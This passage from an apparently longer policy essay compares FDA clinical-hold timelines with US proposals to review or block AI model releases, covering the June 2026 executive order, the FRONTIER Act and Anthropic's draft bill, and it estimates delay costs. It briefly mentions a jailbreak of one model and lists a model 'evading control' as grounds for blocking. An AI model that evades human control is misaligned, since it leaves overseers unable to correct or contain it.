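The year-long holds account for 7.3 of those days, though they affect only one release in fifty. The average delay therefore depends mainly on how often a government would find a fault that nobody knows how to fix. Neither drug data nor three short stoppages can show how often that would happen.

### What a thirty-day reply would guarantee

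If an AI law copied FDA's reply deadline, the regulator would have to answer within thirty days of a developer's complete response to a hold. As with drugs, the regulator could refuse to lift the hold, and the developer could not release the model until it was lifted, even if the deadline passed without an answer.

The government's deadline for replying would matter more for AI than it does for drugs, where faster replies would have helped little in the longest holds. Suppose an AI developer needs two weeks for a repair, and the government takes 30 days to explain the hold and another 30 to answer the developer's response. The hold would last 74 days, about as long as the typical 73-day gap between a developer's frontier models, and the government would account for 60 of those days, or 81 percent.

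Whether a government could answer faster depends on its staff. FDA, which has an experienced workforce, meets its deadline about nine times in ten. The federal bill would give a new Commerce Department office 180 days to write three sets of rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists the office's other duties, which include reviewing incident reports, licensing outside assessors and advising on emergency orders. The number of filings would be small, but each would concern a product that few people outside the company understand.

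There are no published figures yet on how long federal reviews of AI models take. The government already runs a voluntary review, but as of August it had not released the details, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### Waiting periods and blocking powers in US proposals

The voluntary review comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order does not allow the review to be read as a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes.

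An earlier draft of the order set the access period at 90 days, which is longer than the typical gap between frontier models. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, objected to that draft and, in a post, praised the cut to 30 days because it would let companies take part without delaying releases (quoted in Insurance Journal, *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order*, 2026). The 30-day period avoids a delay only if the developer has at least 30 days of its own work left when the access begins. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

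| Measure | Compulsory wait | Who can block a model | Grounds | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's rules for drug trials | 30 days | FDA | Unreasonable risk, too little information and others | 30 days to answer a complete response; no limit on the hold |
| Executive order, June 2026 | None | Nobody | – | Voluntary access of up to 30 days |
| FRONTIER Act, pending | None | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Orders expire after 45 or 90 days, but the second kind is renewable; 14 days to answer a request to lift |
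| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | None reported | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or damage above $1 billion | None reported for the court |

IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, describes the state laws in California, New York and Illinois as transparency laws. They require developers to publish and report rather than wait for an answer. Some members of Congress were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Rep. Lieu's website.

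#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main federal bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in a House committee. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text published by Rep. Trahan's office, would require a developer to publish a report on a new model's risks no later than the model's release, so it could do both on the same day.

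The Secretary of Commerce could stop the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Help with weapons counts only if it is "not otherwise publicly available". If Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 jailbreak is right, that order would probably have failed this test.

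The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. This order lasts at most 45 days. A developer who applies within ten days gets a hearing and a decision within thirty days, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The Secretary can then issue a final order, which requires a full written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the current facts. One federal court in Washington can overturn a final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

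A first order could therefore last up to 135 days without renewal, somewhat longer than the 111-day median for drug holds that FDA lifted within a year. But if a developer asks for a hearing and the Secretary has not decided by day 45, the provisional order lapses. The Secretary can't then issue a final order, or another provisional one on the same facts. An FDA hold would stay in place if FDA were similarly late in deciding.

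If such orders were as rare as FDA's holds over observed harm, affecting 1.3 percent of releases, and each lasted 135 days, they would add an average of less than two days per release. If every order were renewed until it had lasted a full year, the average would be just under five days.

An order could be much harsher for the developer than these averages suggest. By default, it also covers later versions of the model and new models trained largely on the model's outputs. In the earlier calculation, the delay to users was short because the developer could release its next model, but a developer under such an order couldn't count on escaping the hold that way.

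The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a developer who built an equally dangerous model with less computing would face no order. Officials could raise the threshold but not lower it.

#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's proposal would make blocking a model harder. Politico published the confidential draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its thresholds, which are close to those of the FRONTIER Act. Outside evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal court to block the model. A model already on sale would presumably stay on sale during the case.

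The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the court is not also told to consider the harm of leaving the model available. That is a serious flaw in a law meant to balance both harms. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise part of the draft after the criticism, but the promise concerned its wording on state laws.

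The draft looks less surprising after what happened in June. The letter ordering Anthropic to cut off access took effect immediately and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic still said that day that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts".

### Whether the delay is worth its cost

The White House has said that overseeing AI models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", as quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. PBS reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) that Trump postponed signing an order similar to the one of 2 June over worries that it could weaken the country's technological lead.

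The events of June give a more concrete argument against delay. Partners were using Mythos 5 to find and fix weaknesses in software until the order cut off their access. In Anthropic's tests, several rival models could also find the flaws that had alarmed the government, and those models stayed on the market. If that is correct, the order weakened defenders while barely hindering attackers. A hold on one company's model will often have this problem.

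The best case for accepting delay starts with the fact that users usually lose only the difference between the new model and the last one. A patient waiting for a trial may have no other treatment, but a programmer waiting for Fable 5 could keep using Opus 4.8. A dangerous phase 1 trial also injures only some of its few dozen participants, whereas a model can reach hundreds of millions of people within days, and a cyberattack or biological weapon made with its help can harm people who never chose to use it. Review also makes companies produce information about their products that they might otherwise never collect, a benefit the AI Now Institute emphasizes in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024).

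How these arguments balance depends largely on the assumed size of the disaster. Suppose a new model is worth five cents a day more than the old one to each of 200 million users, or $10 million a day. A 51-day delay then costs $510 million. To justify that cost, the review would have to cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster by 51 percentage points per release, which is hard to believe. For a $100 billion disaster, a cut of about half a percentage point would be enough.

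A two-day delay, roughly what the FRONTIER Act might cause, would cost $20 million. It would be justified if it cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster by two percentage points. Someone who doubts that AI will cause anything worse than a $1 billion disaster could still support a power to block dangerous models, while rejecting a thirty-day wait and open-ended holds over missing paperwork.
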